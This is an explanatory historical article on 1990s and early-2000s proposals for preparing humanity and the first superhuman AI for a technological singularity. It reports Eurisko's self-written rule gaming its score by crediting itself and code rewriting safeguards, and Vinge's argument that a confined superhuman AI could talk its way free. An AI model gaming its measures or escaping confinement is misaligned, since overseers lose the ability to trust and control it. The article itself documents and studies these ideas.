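# Transition guides and preparing humanity for a technological singularity: the early proposals and how they were judged

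## What "preparing for the singularity" meant

Futurists of the 1990s used "technological singularity" to mean the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, after which they expected human forecasts to fail. Between about 1993 and 2004, a small circle of AI theorists and transhumanists (people who favour using technology to extend human abilities and lifespans) debated how humanity could get through it. They disagreed about whether to prepare the public, the first superhuman mind, or the laws and institutions around both.

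### From the intelligence explosion to the singularity

The idea of a technological singularity is older than the term. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments, quotes Alan Turing, who in 1951 expected thinking machines to quickly outstrip human powers and at some stage take control. In 1959 the British statistician I. J. Good described machines designing better machines, and he gave the argument its standard form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. He argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence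 far behind.

Good opened the paper by declaring that human survival depends on building such a machine early, and he thought it more likely than not that one would exist before the twentieth century ended. The forecast was wrong, but the argument lasted, as did Good's condition that the machine is the last invention people need to make only if it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge quoted that condition in full in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He thought Good had passed over it too lightly, and wrote that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

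Vinge first wrote about the singularity in print in a 1983 opinion piece for the magazine *Omni*, according to his *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. His 1993 paper, for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, became the text that later writers argued with. In it he named four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that are "awake", large networks that wake up together with their users, interfaces so intimate that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human intellect. The first three depend largely on computer hardware, and he inferred from the steady trend in hardware that superhuman intelligence would arrive within thirty years. He added that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He also described how he might be wrong. If single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed, the computers of the day might fall short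 of a brain by ten orders of magnitude. Hardware progress would then level off in the early 2000s, and no singularity would follow.

Vinge thought that nobody could prevent the singularity if it was possible. Advances in automation bring such a strong competitive advantage, whether economic, military or even artistic, that he believed banning them would only ensure that someone else made them first. He also rejected physical confinement and built-in rules as safeguards. A confined mind that thinks a million times faster than its keepers, he argued, would have years of its own time to devise "helpful advice" that would also set it free. Rules strict enough for safety would make a machine less able, and he expected human competition to favour the more dangerous models. Vinge argued from incentives and cited no historical case; the only ban on thinking machines he mentioned is in Frank Herbert's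 novel *Dune*.

But Vinge also wrote that "we have the freedom to establish initial conditions", and so to make things happen in ways "less inimical than others". He compared this to starting an avalanche, where a small push is enough but it may not be clear which push is right, and he did not claim to know. He had hoped that using computers to amplify human intelligence would prove clearly safer. Near the end of *The Coming Technological Singularity*, he conceded that he could say only that such projects deserved consideration and might give people more options. Most of the proposals of the following decade amount to competing views about which initial conditions to set.

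The word "singularity" soon took on several meanings. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an independent AI theorist whose essays and emails make up much of the surviving record, complained about this in a March 2000 letter to a programming magazine, which he reposted in *Re: What is the singularity?* (Yudkowsky, 2001). Vinge had borrowed the term from the centre of a black hole, where the known laws of physics break down, to describe a future containing beings more intelligent than the person trying to imagine it. Some people then drew graphs to calculate the date, others speculated that the curve of progress would go to infinity, and eventually "singularity" could mean any steep line on a chart. Yudkowsky insisted on the original meaning, the rise of greater-than-human intelligence and the failure of prediction that results.

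This disagreement affects how people would prepare. Someone who expects the main problem to be rapid change will want people who can cope with it, while someone more worried about a new kind of mind will care more about what that mind is like.

### The people and the lists

The discussion ran mostly by email, first on the Extropians mailing list. The list belonged to the Extropy Institute, which Max More and Tom Morrow founded in 1992 to promote an optimistic and at first strongly libertarian transhumanism. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, a notice for a searchable copy of the archive, names Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom, Robin Hanson, Marvin Minsky, Ray Kurzweil and Julian Assange among the members.

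In April 1999 Yudkowsky started a separate mailing list for people who wanted to do something about the singularity. He defined a Singularitarian as someone who works to bring it about, and in *The Singularitarian Principles* Yudkowsky (2000) stressed that belief alone was not enough. In 1999 he emphasised speed, and safety became part of the aim later, as his ideas about AI developed. In his announcement, *LIST: Singularitarians* (1999), he made three complaints about the Extropians list: too little discussion of what to do now, too many poor posts, and nobody with the resources to act. He approved each member personally. Since the movement had more brains than money, he would relax the standard of dedication for "any random millionaire" with a slight interest. The rules allowed business plans, requests for web space and advice on popularising the singularity. With narrow exceptions, they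 excluded philosophy, ethics and the question of whether a given future is desirable in principle.

A third list, SL4, took its name from the highest step on Yudkowsky's scale of how much future technology a person can consider calmly. It was running by 2 April 2000. That day, in a thread about a *Washington Post* article, Greg A (2000) proposed using automation to extend humanity's control of the universe while holding back any growth that would dilute "our essential humanity". The lists overlapped. In *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, Yudkowsky invited subscribers to a live discussion and thanked the Extropy Institute for the use of its chat server. He also warned that advanced topics were usually preferred to the basics on SL4.

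The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small American charity later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave the activists a formal organisation. Yudkowsky's *The Plan to Singularity* dates it to July 2000. In June 2001 the institute published his *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, the longest technical document of the period.

All this involved very few people. The World Transhumanist Association, a broader group that Bostrom and David Pearce founded in 1998, had about 3,000 members in the mid-2000s, and many transhumanists doubted that any sudden singularity would happen. The evidence consists mainly of essays and mailing-list archives, in which enthusiasts wrote for other enthusiasts. Members of the Singularitarian list had to treat posts as semi-confidential unless the sender marked them public. These sources are good evidence of what the participants proposed,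 but not of how the public would have reacted or whether any of the proposals would have worked.

### The basic terms

A seed AI starts below human level and improves itself by redesigning its own program. Yudkowsky's closest historical example was Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that used rules of thumb, some of which could rewrite others. For example, one rule was to investigate extreme cases, and another rule changed it to investigate cases close to the extremes. Eurisko had no general intelligence, so its self-improvement never became self-sustaining. A true seed AI would understand its own design well enough to keep improving it.

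Friendly AI is Yudkowsky's term for an AI that benefits and does not harm humans, however intelligent it becomes. If someone asked a very powerful machine to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical conjecture, a machine whose only goal was the answer might turn the whole Solar System into computing hardware and kill everyone in the process. A Friendly AI would work on the problem without doing this, because it would understand that the person asking would never have wanted it. Yudkowsky ruled out any design whose safety depends on keeping the machine stupid or misinformed, because he thought such a design must eventually fail.

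Uploading means transferring a human mind to a computer. In the version Yudkowsky describes, a microscopic robot enters a patient's brain, studies one neuron until it can predict the neuron's output, and then takes over its function. Robots repeat this for every neuron. If the procedure works, the patient stays conscious throughout and ends up running on a machine.

A hard takeoff is a rise from roughly human to vastly superhuman intelligence too fast for society to respond. For example, a laboratory's program might be about as capable as one of its engineers on Friday and beyond anyone's understanding by Monday, before most of the world has heard of it. Yudkowsky's own definitions differ slightly. The glossary of *Creating Friendly AI* gives a duration of "days or hours". Two months later, Yudkowsky (2001), in *Milestones for GISAI*, defined a hard takeoff as a rise that needs no significant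 further human input and does not halt until the AI is well past human intelligence. Such a rise could in principle take a year. Under both definitions, outsiders get little chance to correct a mistake once the rise has begun.

A slow singularity may lead to a world just as strange as a hard takeoff would, but it takes years or decades, so people and institutions have time to adapt. For example, AI systems might overtake accountants in one decade and surgeons and physicists in the next, while schools change what they teach and parliaments revise the law several times.

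In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky argued that beliefs about the singularity should make little difference to what a Singularitarian does. He thought someone who expects only a huge economic boom should divide their efforts in about the same way as someone who expects humans to become gods. That may hold for people trying to bring about the singularity, but it is much less convincing for people who want to prepare for it, because the speed of the change affects which preparations have time to work.

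### Three kinds of preparation

Preparation first meant educating the public about the singularity. John Smart, a teacher in Los Angeles, ran a website called Singularity Watch for this purpose, and Molloy (2000), in *Re: Simplify! A modest proposal...*, copied its text to the Extropians list. Smart placed the singularity between 10 and 140 years away. He offered mailing lists with news of conferences and classes, a reading list, advice on investing in fast-growing technologies, and "homework", which was buying and reading Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He promised readers that they would make better personal and societal decisions as they managed the transition. He also disputed the view that life after the singularity would be wholly incomprehensible to people living before it. If that view were right, much of his teaching would be pointless.

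Yudkowsky's institute concentrated on preparing the first superhuman AI to guide humanity through the singularity. Before the AI surpassed its designers, they would have to give it the right goals and a way to correct those goals. *Creating Friendly AI* calls the finished AI the Transition Guide.

Preparing institutions means having laws, regulators, courts or international agreements in place before the singularity, such as a statute that requires AI laboratories to report dangerous experiments. Vinge's argument about competition is a strong objection to laws meant to stop AI altogether. It is a weaker objection to laws that change how people build AI, provided that they do not make the products much worse.

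These activities can support one another. A campaign to inform voters may lead to a law that requires safer machines. But success in one does not guarantee success in another, since a laboratory could still build an unsafe seed AI even if the public understood the technology well.

### Three strengths of claim

A writer who recommends preparation may be claiming that it helps, that it is necessary, or that it decides the outcome. Preparation helps if it makes a good outcome more likely, for example by raising the chance from 40 to 45 per cent. It is necessary if a good outcome has no real chance without it. Preparation that raises the chance from zero to 45 per cent is necessary, though disaster is still more likely. Preparation decides the outcome only if it raises the chance from zero to 100 per cent, so that things go well with it and badly without it, whatever else happens.

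The stronger claims are easier to refute. A critic can refute the claim that preparation is necessary by describing one believable path to a good outcome without it, and the claim that preparation decides the outcome by describing one believable path to disaster despite it. To refute the weaker claim that preparation helps, a critic has to show that it makes no difference or does harm.

Smart claimed only that preparing people would lead to better decisions. Vinge's remark about initial conditions is about as modest, since he says only that some beginnings are less harmful than others. Yudkowsky claimed far more for preparing the machine. He wrote that what is at stake in Friendly AI "is, simply, the future of humanity", and that the good from success and the harm from failure could both be arbitrarily large. That comes close to saying that the machine's design decides the outcome, but it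 does not apply to preparing the public.

In 2001, for example, a speaker might have given a public lecture on AI at a city library, explaining seed AI and hard takeoffs to sixty people. Such a lecture is a way of preparing people, and it probably helps a little. Some of the audience may be harder to panic or deceive later, and a few may choose their studies or investments differently. Even this small benefit is a guess until somebody compares attendees with similar people who stayed at home.

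Whether the lecture is necessary depends on the kind of singularity. In a hard takeoff, the machine's goals are already set when it begins, and an informed audience of sixty cannot change them. A Friendly machine could treat people who skipped the lecture as well as those who came, and attending would protect no one from a machine that was not Friendly. In a slow singularity, the public has years to vote, buy, protest and change its mind, so a broadly informed public might well be necessary. Even then, no single lecture would be necessary, because people could learn the same things from a book or another speaker.

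Now suppose that a programmer in the audience joins an AI project and two years later finds the flaw that would have made its machine lethal. The lecture then mattered enormously, but only through that programmer's work on the machine, and the other fifty-nine listeners didn't need to be there. An organiser who hopes for this result has a reason to choose the audience carefully, as Yudkowsky did with his list, and much less reason to fill the hall.

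## Preparing people: future shock, and whom to tell

Even if an organiser fills the hall, some of the audience may find the subject too strange or frightening to take in. Transhumanists called this reaction future shock. Their proposals for dealing with it ranged from telling most people about the singularity as quickly as possible to hoping that most would not hear of the singularity until it was over.

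### Future shock and the shock levels

The American futurist Alvin Toffler made the phrase famous with *Future Shock*, a 1970 bestseller he wrote with his wife, Heidi. He used it to mean the distress that individuals and whole societies feel when too much changes in too short a time. He was describing changes his readers were already living through, as industrial society gave way to what he called a super-industrial one.

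In 1999 Yudkowsky borrowed the phrase "future shock" to describe people's reactions to ideas about the future. His scale of shock levels ranks technologies in five steps by how startling they are.

| Level | What a person at this level can consider calmly | Who is typically there, in Yudkowsky's view |
|---|---|---|
| SL0 | Technology already in everyday use | The average person, most journalists and politicians |
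| SL1 | Virtual reality, living to be a hundred | Programmers, scientists, early adopters of gadgets |
| SL2 | Medical immortality, travel between planets, major genetic engineering | Science-fiction fans |
| SL3 | Nanotechnology that builds objects atom by atom, human-level AI, uploading | Transhumanists |
| SL4 | The singularity, minds vastly beyond the human, the end of life as we know it | Singularitarians |

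Someone who has read three novels about uploading but still finds the idea revolting is below SL3, because having heard of a technology is not enough to reach its level. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes nanotechnology, gave its readers a quick way to find their own level, which is the one where everything lower on the scale seems dull and everything higher seems cranky.

In October 2000 a member of the Extropians list suggested that New Age believers score high on the scale and merely lack critical thinking. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant it to measure what people can take in stride, but nearly everyone was using it to describe what fascinated them. By the original measure, he joked, New Agers are at about SL −3, since pyramids still impress them. He thought he should probably accept the popular usage and revise his document one day. But anyone preparing an audience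 needs the original meaning, because some people who are fascinated enough to attend a lecture on superintelligence may still panic during it.

A later blog post, *Shock Levels are Point Estimates*, treats the levels as a measure of belief and argues that they result from bad reasoning. It imagines two futurists judging four technologies: molecular manufacturing, faster-than-light travel, psychic powers and perpetual motion. The ignorant one gives each a 20 per cent chance of arriving within a century. The knowledgeable one gives them 70, 8, 1 and 1 per cent. Both sets of chances add up to 0.8 new technologies on average, so both futurists should expect about the same amount of change. But if each pictures only the most likely future, the ignorant one sees no new technology, while the knowledgeable one sees molecular manufacturing and so seems to have the higher shock level. The post makes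 an exception for SL4, which concerns the consequences of one technology instead of the sum of many.

Several readers objected that the scale measures comfort rather than belief. One pointed out that a person who stands at the edge of a cliff every day for a month will probably be less afraid by the end, without learning anything new about cliffs. Another, a former Singularitarian, was comfortable discussing the wildest scenarios without expecting any of them to happen.

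The objectors had Yudkowsky's definition right, but comfort in discussion is a weak guide to how people will cope. A subscriber to the SL4 list might talk cheerfully for years about the end of all human employment and still be devastated by losing a job. The scale may help a writer decide how to introduce the singularity, but it is little help with Toffler's problem of how people will live through the change itself.

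In 1996, Damien Sullivan, a member of the Extropians list, assumed that a child from a few thousand years ago, raised today, would grow up much like any other child, and suspected that some flexible adults from that time could have adjusted too. If so, much depends on how long people have to adjust. A slow singularity might give children time to grow up with each new stage, but a hard takeoff would be over too quickly for that.

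### A letter to most of humanity

The first campaign came before the scale. In November 1996 a member of the Extropians list urged the others to spread their ideas like a brushfire. Yudkowsky (1996), then seventeen, proposed a way to do this in *Extropian Form Letter*. He wanted the list to agree on an outline that any member could turn into an article, a letter or a pamphlet for readers who had never heard of the singularity. He expected the idea of the singularity to spread faster than Extropian culture as a whole because it was smaller and easier to remember.

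His working title was "History Ends In 2025, If We're Smart Enough." "History ends" was meant to grab attention, the date to add urgency, and the last clause to separate the message from environmental warnings and religious prophecies. The fifteen-point outline started with the growth of computing power, defined the singularity, and introduced a "doomsday faction" and an "uploading faction". It then explained how nanotechnology would replace the economy and might destroy the planet through "gray goo", a mass of tiny machines that consume everything to copy themselves. The final point was that history is about to end.

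Later that evening, Yudkowsky gave his reasons. He put doomsday early because it seemed to be most people's instinctive reaction, and because a possible threat holds a reader's attention. He put uploading next to calm that reaction and make the singularity attractive, since "we don't want federal bans on nanotech". He included gray goo partly because readers had a right to know about it and partly because it was gripping. When another member questioned the forecasts, he refused to discuss them. He wanted no debate and no complete explanation, only an idea that would "infect a majority of the human race ASAP".

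Kennita Watson, a technical writer who had run for office several times as a Libertarian, thought the letter would fail even at that. Watson expected most readers to dislike hearing that their society was about to be replaced, and to associate the message with the street-corner prophets who were becoming more common as the year 2000 approached. Watson thought people would remember only the catchphrase, which might inspire some unstable group to try to kill everyone. Watson was already an Extropian and wanted to live forever, but did not find uploading attractive either, because having a body was pleasant. Watson proposed showing people how their lives would improve, and describing the economy as changing form instead of disappearing.

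Sullivan asked whether the package was aimed at the masses or at technical people, and how peasants in Bangladesh and Africa were likely to respond to it. The next day Sullivan made two stronger objections. The first was that the most useful readers are also the most likely to think about what they read, so one weak argument about computing power would make them doubt the rest. The second was that the kind of people the message attracted might affect how the singularity turned out. Sullivan expected to die or live under tight constraints if Nazi scientists or paranoid survivalists triggered it, but saw some chance of being spared, or even of becoming superhuman too, if nice people did.

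This last objection would apply even if the letter worked perfectly. It holds only if the character of the people who build the first superhuman mind carries over into what that mind does, which is less obvious for a machine than for an enhanced human. If it does carry over, reaching more people is not automatically better, and a campaign built on alarm may recruit the wrong ones.

Yudkowsky accepted much of the criticism. He agreed to replace the "end" of history with "new beginnings", though he worried about sounding New Age, and to mention disembodied uploading only with good reason. But a critic had also told him that people want to be at the helm, not run over by a juggernaut, and he could think of no way around that "without just plain lying". He settled for a nicer presentation, in which "we" would have powers beyond "our" imagination.

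The exchange also covered memetic engineering, the list's term for deliberately designing ideas ("memes") to spread from person to person. When a correspondent said that it looked like ordinary sales, Yudkowsky answered that a memetic engineer can change an idea's content as well as its presentation, so that people remember it and pass it on. He did not intend to add self-righteousness to the idea of the singularity, even if the idea died out without it, though he might add a small dose to keep out worse kinds. Memetic engineering carries a risk, because an author who edits a forecast to make it spread has less reason to keep it accurate. The forecast in the title was wrong in any case, and so was Yudkowsky's own view at the time that the singularity might quite possibly come before 2000.

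### Telling only the people who can help

Three years later, Yudkowsky had reversed the strategy. *The Plan to Singularity*, which he wrote in 1999 and 2000, proposed to reach the singularity by building a seed AI, ideally by 2005 and at the latest by 2010. He wanted publicity to gain active supporters without creating opponents. He wanted programmers and internet tycoons to get the whole idea, and he wanted other technology enthusiasts, from science-fiction fans to *Wired* readers, to feel that the singularity belonged to them. Everyone else appears mainly as a source of trouble. His list of people whose reactions he had to worry about included politicians, televangelists, Greenpeace, the middle class and truck drivers who had lost their jobs.

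He planned publicity in three stages:

- In the short term he wanted founders, funders, writers and brilliant programmers, and he would look for them through outlets such as the technology site Slashdot and the science-fiction magazine *Analog*. He estimated that it takes at least 1,000 readers to produce one helpful Singularitarian. An audience already at SL2 or SL3 might do ten times better. At those rates, ten helpers would require 10,000 ordinary readers or 1,000 well-chosen ones.
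- In the middle term he hoped for a "Silicon Crusade", with articles in *Wired* and respected spokesmen such as the open-source programmer Eric S. Raymond. He had given up on approaching famous people directly, since most of them protected themselves from strangers. They would have to read about the singularity and make contact themselves.
- The general public came last, and only if necessary. If the project could get all the way to the singularity without becoming a public issue, Yudkowsky thought that "maybe we should".

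The easiest path Yudkowsky described needed rich supporters in Silicon Valley, company bosses who did not mind using AI, and supercomputer vendors who either believed in the project or chose to ignore it when the final program was ready to run. It also needed politicians to stay out, television to show no fad programmes about the singularity, and opponents of technology to be busy with something else. Yudkowsky had once planned to run the final program across the internet, but dropped the idea largely because it would have given protesters and regulators a highly visible target.

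Yudkowsky gave several reasons for telling so few people. The project needed rare talents and large donations, and he thought mass publicity was an inefficient way to find either. He noted that even charities that ask the public for small gifts usually get 80 per cent of their money from a few large donors. Publicity was also risky, because a substantial fraction of the population was likely to react badly, which could lead to crippling laws. In the preface to *The Singularitarian Principles*, he pictured programmers openly discussing how to start the singularity on a planet where every personal computer had its own AI. If the singularity then happened in public and took longer than milliseconds, he expected "a madhouse". He also thought there was no time for the public to calm down, because war fought with nanotechnology could wipe out humanity, perhaps within a few years, and only a superhuman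 mind could reliably prevent it.

The argument depends mostly on its last part. If delay means extinction, almost any public debate is too slow, and keeping quiet looks like the responsible choice. If there are several decades to spare, the benefits of consulting people start to outweigh the harm from delay. Yudkowsky chose 2010 as his deadline for getting ahead of nanotechnology, and that year passed without any nanotechnology weapons. His strategy for the public depended on a forecast that was wrong by a wide margin, though he could not have known this in 1999 and did allow that progress might be slower.

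He also doubted that silence would last. It depended on nobody outside a small minority hearing about the singularity, believing it or passing it on, which he called "a pretty fragile situation". He thought the idea was powerful enough that someone else would spread it if his side did not. He expected hostile versions to appear whatever he did, so supporters would have to spread their own version first, prepare replies, or make the hostile versions harmless enough that nobody acted on them. For the same reason, he saw little point in toning down his more advanced web pages. Likely opponents would accuse the project of plotting the end of humanity whether or not it admitted to it.

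He used the same argument against an ethical objection he had raised himself, that the plan left "the average guy" out of humanity's victory. Since everyone would find out eventually, he considered the question "somewhat moot".

This answer doesn't work, because it matters when people find out. Someone who learns of a dangerous project five years in advance can object, vote or move away, but can do nothing if they learn of it on the last day. Yudkowsky was still hoping for a "rapid, quiet" singularity, which most people would have found out about afterwards. The ethical question goes away only if his hope fails and the public hears early enough to respond.

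Finding out would not have given people a say either. Yudkowsky regarded the deepest decisions about the AI as engineering questions, and thought that engineers should make them rather than a board, a government or even a vote of the whole planet. He distrusted concentrated power, including his own, and wanted an organisation so open that its engineers could leave and take the code with them. This openness protected the engineers from interference but gave a truck driver no way to object.

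Two smaller proposals in *The Plan to Singularity* did take the public into account. The first was to make it easy for small donors to contribute, because "It's Their Planet Too". The second was to speed up stabilising uses of AI, such as programs that teach, and to avoid speeding up those that would cause mass unemployment. *The Plan to Singularity* warned that even AI below human level could put people out of work faster than they could retrain. The second proposal is one of the few from the period that would have helped ordinary people cope with change, including those who had never heard of the singularity.

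The hope for a quiet public did not last long. In April 2000, the computer scientist Bill Joy warned in *Wired*, the magazine Yudkowsky had picked for his crusade, that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could make humans an endangered species. He called for scientists to give up the most dangerous research. Joy had spread the idea in much the hostile form that Yudkowsky had predicted. After the chatbot ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, AI became part of everyday conversation and politics. By then, Yudkowsky himself wanted the public to hear. In 2025 he and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers that calls for an international halt to the development of superhuman AI. Such a halt would need the support of the public, not only of insiders, because governments would have to impose it and they listen to voters.

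### Introducing the idea in steps

Even under the selective strategy, writers had to address strangers, and Yudkowsky turned the shock levels into a practical rule for doing so. He advised writers to avoid raising an audience by more than two levels at once. An introductory article for readers at SL1 or SL2 could discuss nanotechnology and AI, and say that nobody can predict what a smarter mind would do, but it should leave out godlike machines and the feedback loop in which AI improves itself. Vivid descriptions of SL4 were for readers already at SL2 or above. He reasoned that future shock strengthens any reaction, good or bad, so a writer needs enough of it to interest people but not much more.

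The web allowed the steps to be spread over several documents. A "first-step" document was a magazine article, an interview or any page that outsiders were likely to come across. It pointed readers who wanted more to "second-step" pages, which led to long technical essays. Yudkowsky also warned that readers who try to repeat a careful argument to their friends give only the highlights, in the wrong order, so a first-step document had to contain nothing that would cause panic if quoted badly.

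Leaving things out can lead to accusations of deception, and Yudkowsky had a rule for that too, called "invariance under the whole story". An author may leave out the scale of what is coming, but the benefits, risks and moral reasons given to a beginner must still hold once the beginner has read everything. For example, a writer who expects superhuman AIs to rebuild the Solar System molecule by molecule may tell newcomers that greater intelligence could help to heal the world. The same writer may not describe a team of slightly improved humans making scientific discoveries, because the writer expects a different future. Yudkowsky also wrote that it would be unethical to let readers fall in love with the prospect of becoming godlike and then use their attachment to persuade them that there is no risk.

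The rule excludes outright lies but is weaker against convenient vagueness. Yudkowsky advised authors to say little in a first-step document about what form superhuman help would take, so that each reader could imagine something comfortable. His 1996 letter said that "we" would have powers beyond imagination. That might barely satisfy the rule, as long as he believed that everyone would share those powers. But readers could easily take "we" to mean that people like them would be in charge, which he had admitted he could not honestly promise.

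On 2 January 2000, in *Memetics*, Yudkowsky (2000) condensed the strategy into ten rules for transhumanists, written in mock-biblical English. They should ask their audience to take the subject seriously and keep a sense of humour. They should make people feel some future shock, but not so much that they run "screaming into the night". In interviews they should refuse to follow the script that an opponent of technology expects. They should share their strong emotions without shame, and offer knowledge and relief for the poor before immortality and wealth, which many people had learned to consider improper wishes. They should answer quasi-religious objections with higher feelings, such as courage and the wish to heal the world, instead of complaining about superstition. They should give web references, because 2,500 words are never enough, and put their caveats there. Everything they said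 had to be true, and remain true in the light of the whole story.

The advice about caveats is the most doubtful. Only some readers of a magazine article follow its links, usually the most interested ones. The rest would read the hopeful part and miss the qualifications, and they are the people a campaign of public preparation should worry about most.

Anders Sandberg, a Swedish transhumanist, welcomed the rule about limiting future shock. He wrote that far too many transhumanists ignored it and either frightened people or came across as "space cadets". The Australian science writer and novelist Damien Broderick was less convinced by the rule against showing disbelief. After decades of writing for the public, he had found that most readers smirk and turn the page when an author simply announces what transhumanists take for granted. Pretending to share their disbelief at first was a way to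 keep them reading.

Yudkowsky replied by asking whether Broderick had ever watched someone turn the page, and whether he had asked those readers to take the subject seriously. He also asked whether people gave up after one shock level or two, and how many still found nanotechnology shocking now that *Time* magazine had featured it. Yudkowsky conceded that he did not know the equivalent answers for his own method of mixing technology with a moral quest.

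The rule of two levels was a guess that agreed with the experience of people who had talked to many audiences. Nobody in these exchanges reported testing it, though a test would have been inexpensive. A magazine could have printed two versions of an article, one reaching two levels above its typical reader and one reaching three, sent them to subscribers at random, and counted who followed the link and who wrote in to complain. Yudkowsky's figure of one helper per thousand readers was also a rough estimate, from one of his own websites.

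The rule was also least helpful to the people who most needed help. Someone at SL0 who goes up two levels reaches medical immortality, which is still well short of the singularity. Yudkowsky recognized this and wrote that it is impossible to say much about the singularity below SL3. He thought writers might have to accept a jump of three levels when the time came to address the general public. The Foresight Institute suggested rewording descriptions of SL4 to make them friendlier to newcomers. Friendlier wording may well keep people reading, but it doesn't change what they have to come to terms with.

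### Advice for people who have already heard

Some readers got to the advanced pages anyway and were frightened. *Singularitarian FAQ*, which Gordon Worley, a member of the Singularitarian circle, wrote for people who already knew transhumanist ideas, included an entry for them headed "I'm scared. What should I do?" Worley gave two possible explanations: the reader might have a mild case of future shock, which should pass, or an honest concern about letting the singularity happen. Worley asked people in the second group not to block the project and to work on safe versions of AI and nanotechnology instead. That would improve their chances of going on living much as they did now, while others were free to move on.

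The advice to work on safety is sensible for anyone with the skills. The first diagnosis is hard to reconcile with the rest of the document, in which Worley said the chances of a bad outcome were then high and described a worst case that would end all computation in the universe. A reader who believed this and felt afraid had understood the text correctly. Future shock may make people misjudge a danger, but people can also use the label to dismiss a reasonable objection as a symptom. To decide which has happened in a given case, someone has to examine the danger rather than the reader's feelings.

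Worley had little to offer frightened readers who could not program. He explained that Singularitarians were looking for people who could help build a seed AI and did not want to spread their ideas to everyone, although this would eventually happen by itself. That fits *The Plan to Singularity*, but it gave the least guidance to the readers with the least influence over the outcome.

A broader idea of preparation came up on the Extropians list in May 2001, after one member complained that some predictions of the singularity sounded like Christian sects calling on people to repent before the end of the world. Sandberg agreed. He thought such talk blocked critical thinking, because people asked when the great event would come instead of what their options were. He expected a "swell", a broad change across society that might take a long time, rather than a tiny group suddenly becoming posthuman.

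Samantha Atkins, another member of the list, replied on 14 May. Atkins agreed in part, but expected a much steeper change because the price of new technology would fall so quickly that it would spread extremely fast, even by the relatively slow route of human enhancement. The result would be substantially the same whether a few people advanced first or everyone advanced together. Atkins saw some truth in the religious comparison, since the world as people knew it really was ending. People did not need to repent, but they should ask what they wanted to achieve and become, and how to get there as peaceably as possible. Atkins closed by suggesting that the list get on with "preparing the way" for the change and shape it where it could.

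Atkins named no course, budget or institution, so nobody could have carried out or tested the proposal. But Atkins wanted people to work out what the goal should be, whereas Yudkowsky's publicity plans dealt with how to present a goal he had already chosen. Such a discussion has to start early and involve many people, and it is more useful if the change is gradual, as Sandberg expected, than if it is rapid.

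By 2025 the advice had become much more practical. The *Singularity Survival Guide*, an online project from that year, assumes that the singularity could arrive within five to twenty years and that life afterwards could be close to paradise. It concludes that staying alive until then should be a top priority. Most of its advice is ordinary public-health guidance, such as driving less, choosing safe cars, keeping naloxone at hand in case of a drug overdose, getting vaccinated, treating high blood pressure, and leaving a partner at the first sign of physical abuse. A shorter part on social instability recommends two weeks of food and water, several sources of income, strong friendships, and a plan for leaving a crowded city. Like the letter of 1996, the project aims for a format that people will remember and share.

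The guide avoids many of the difficulties of the earlier campaigns. People can follow its advice, such as wearing a seat belt, without reaching SL4, and the advice is good even if the singularity never comes. As preparation for the singularity, though, it only helps people live long enough to be present. A woman who gives up smoking in 2025 may live to see the first superhuman AI, but quitting does not make that AI more likely to be Friendly, and if the AI is lethal, she will have gained only some extra years.

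One reader marked the guide down, arguing that if the singularity is near, the largest risks are communal, and it is not "prosocial" to maximise one's own flourishing. The guide's creator replied that the steps were quick and cheap and harmed nobody, and that in a rough period society would want more reasonable, well-prepared people to help steer it. The critic accepted this and said they would have voted for a guide framed that way.

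They settled their disagreement over the framing, but the objection still applies to parts of the advice. Vaccination also protects the neighbours, and storing two weeks of food leaves more in the shops for everyone else during a shortage. A plan to leave the city, however, may save one family that goes early, but if a million households have read the same guide, they will congest the same roads.

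## Guiding the machine before it surpasses its makers

Preparing the first superhuman AI, unlike preparing people, was a job for its programmers. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky proposed a way to slow the AI's rise if it began too early, and described the point after which instructions would have no effect.

### Eurisko's missing safeguard

He started with a complaint about Eurisko, Douglas Lenat's program whose rules of thumb could rewrite one another. Eurisko was best known for a war game in which players design a fleet of spaceships under more than a hundred pages of rules. Lenat reported in *EURISKO* (1983) that the program's fleets won the American national tournament in 1981 and 1982, although nobody connected with the program had played the game before the first win. The Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of Its Own* adds that Lenat gave the program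 some help.

Yudkowsky believed that Lenat took "a real (albeit tiny) risk" of a hard takeoff when he first switched Eurisko on. Nobody had run a program of that kind before or yet knew that it could not reach general intelligence. Nothing in the design would have steered a takeoff, so the only safeguard was that Eurisko happened to be incapable of one.

It disturbed Yudkowsky that, as far as he knew, nobody had considered the danger. Before the first nuclear test, scientists on the Manhattan Project had asked whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They allegedly put the chance at three in a million, and three of them later wrote a paper to show that it could not happen. The physicists had a theory that let them do the calculation. Yudkowsky compared the critical mass of a bomb to the level of intelligence at which an AI's self-improvement takes off, but he had no figure for that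 level.

Lenat designed Eurisko so that it could change the code that controlled it, but according to his paper this "always resulted in bugs", which makes the risk look remote. Other episodes are less reassuring. One rule that Eurisko had written soon earned almost the highest possible score, which puzzled Lenat and his colleagues until they found that the rule was adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever Eurisko made a valuable discovery. Since the rules could alter any code, including any safeguard, the team had to put a small part of the program where the rest could not modify it. Another rule called for deleting every rule that Eurisko had written, and by luck that rule was among the first Eurisko deleted.

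Yudkowsky's complaint was therefore slightly unfair, because Eurisko did end up with some protected code. But Lenat added it after something had gone wrong, and it only kept the scores accurate. It would not have given a runaway program good goals. The self-crediting rule also supports Yudkowsky's general worry, since a program far below human intelligence had got around its makers' measure of success, and they needed time to work out how.

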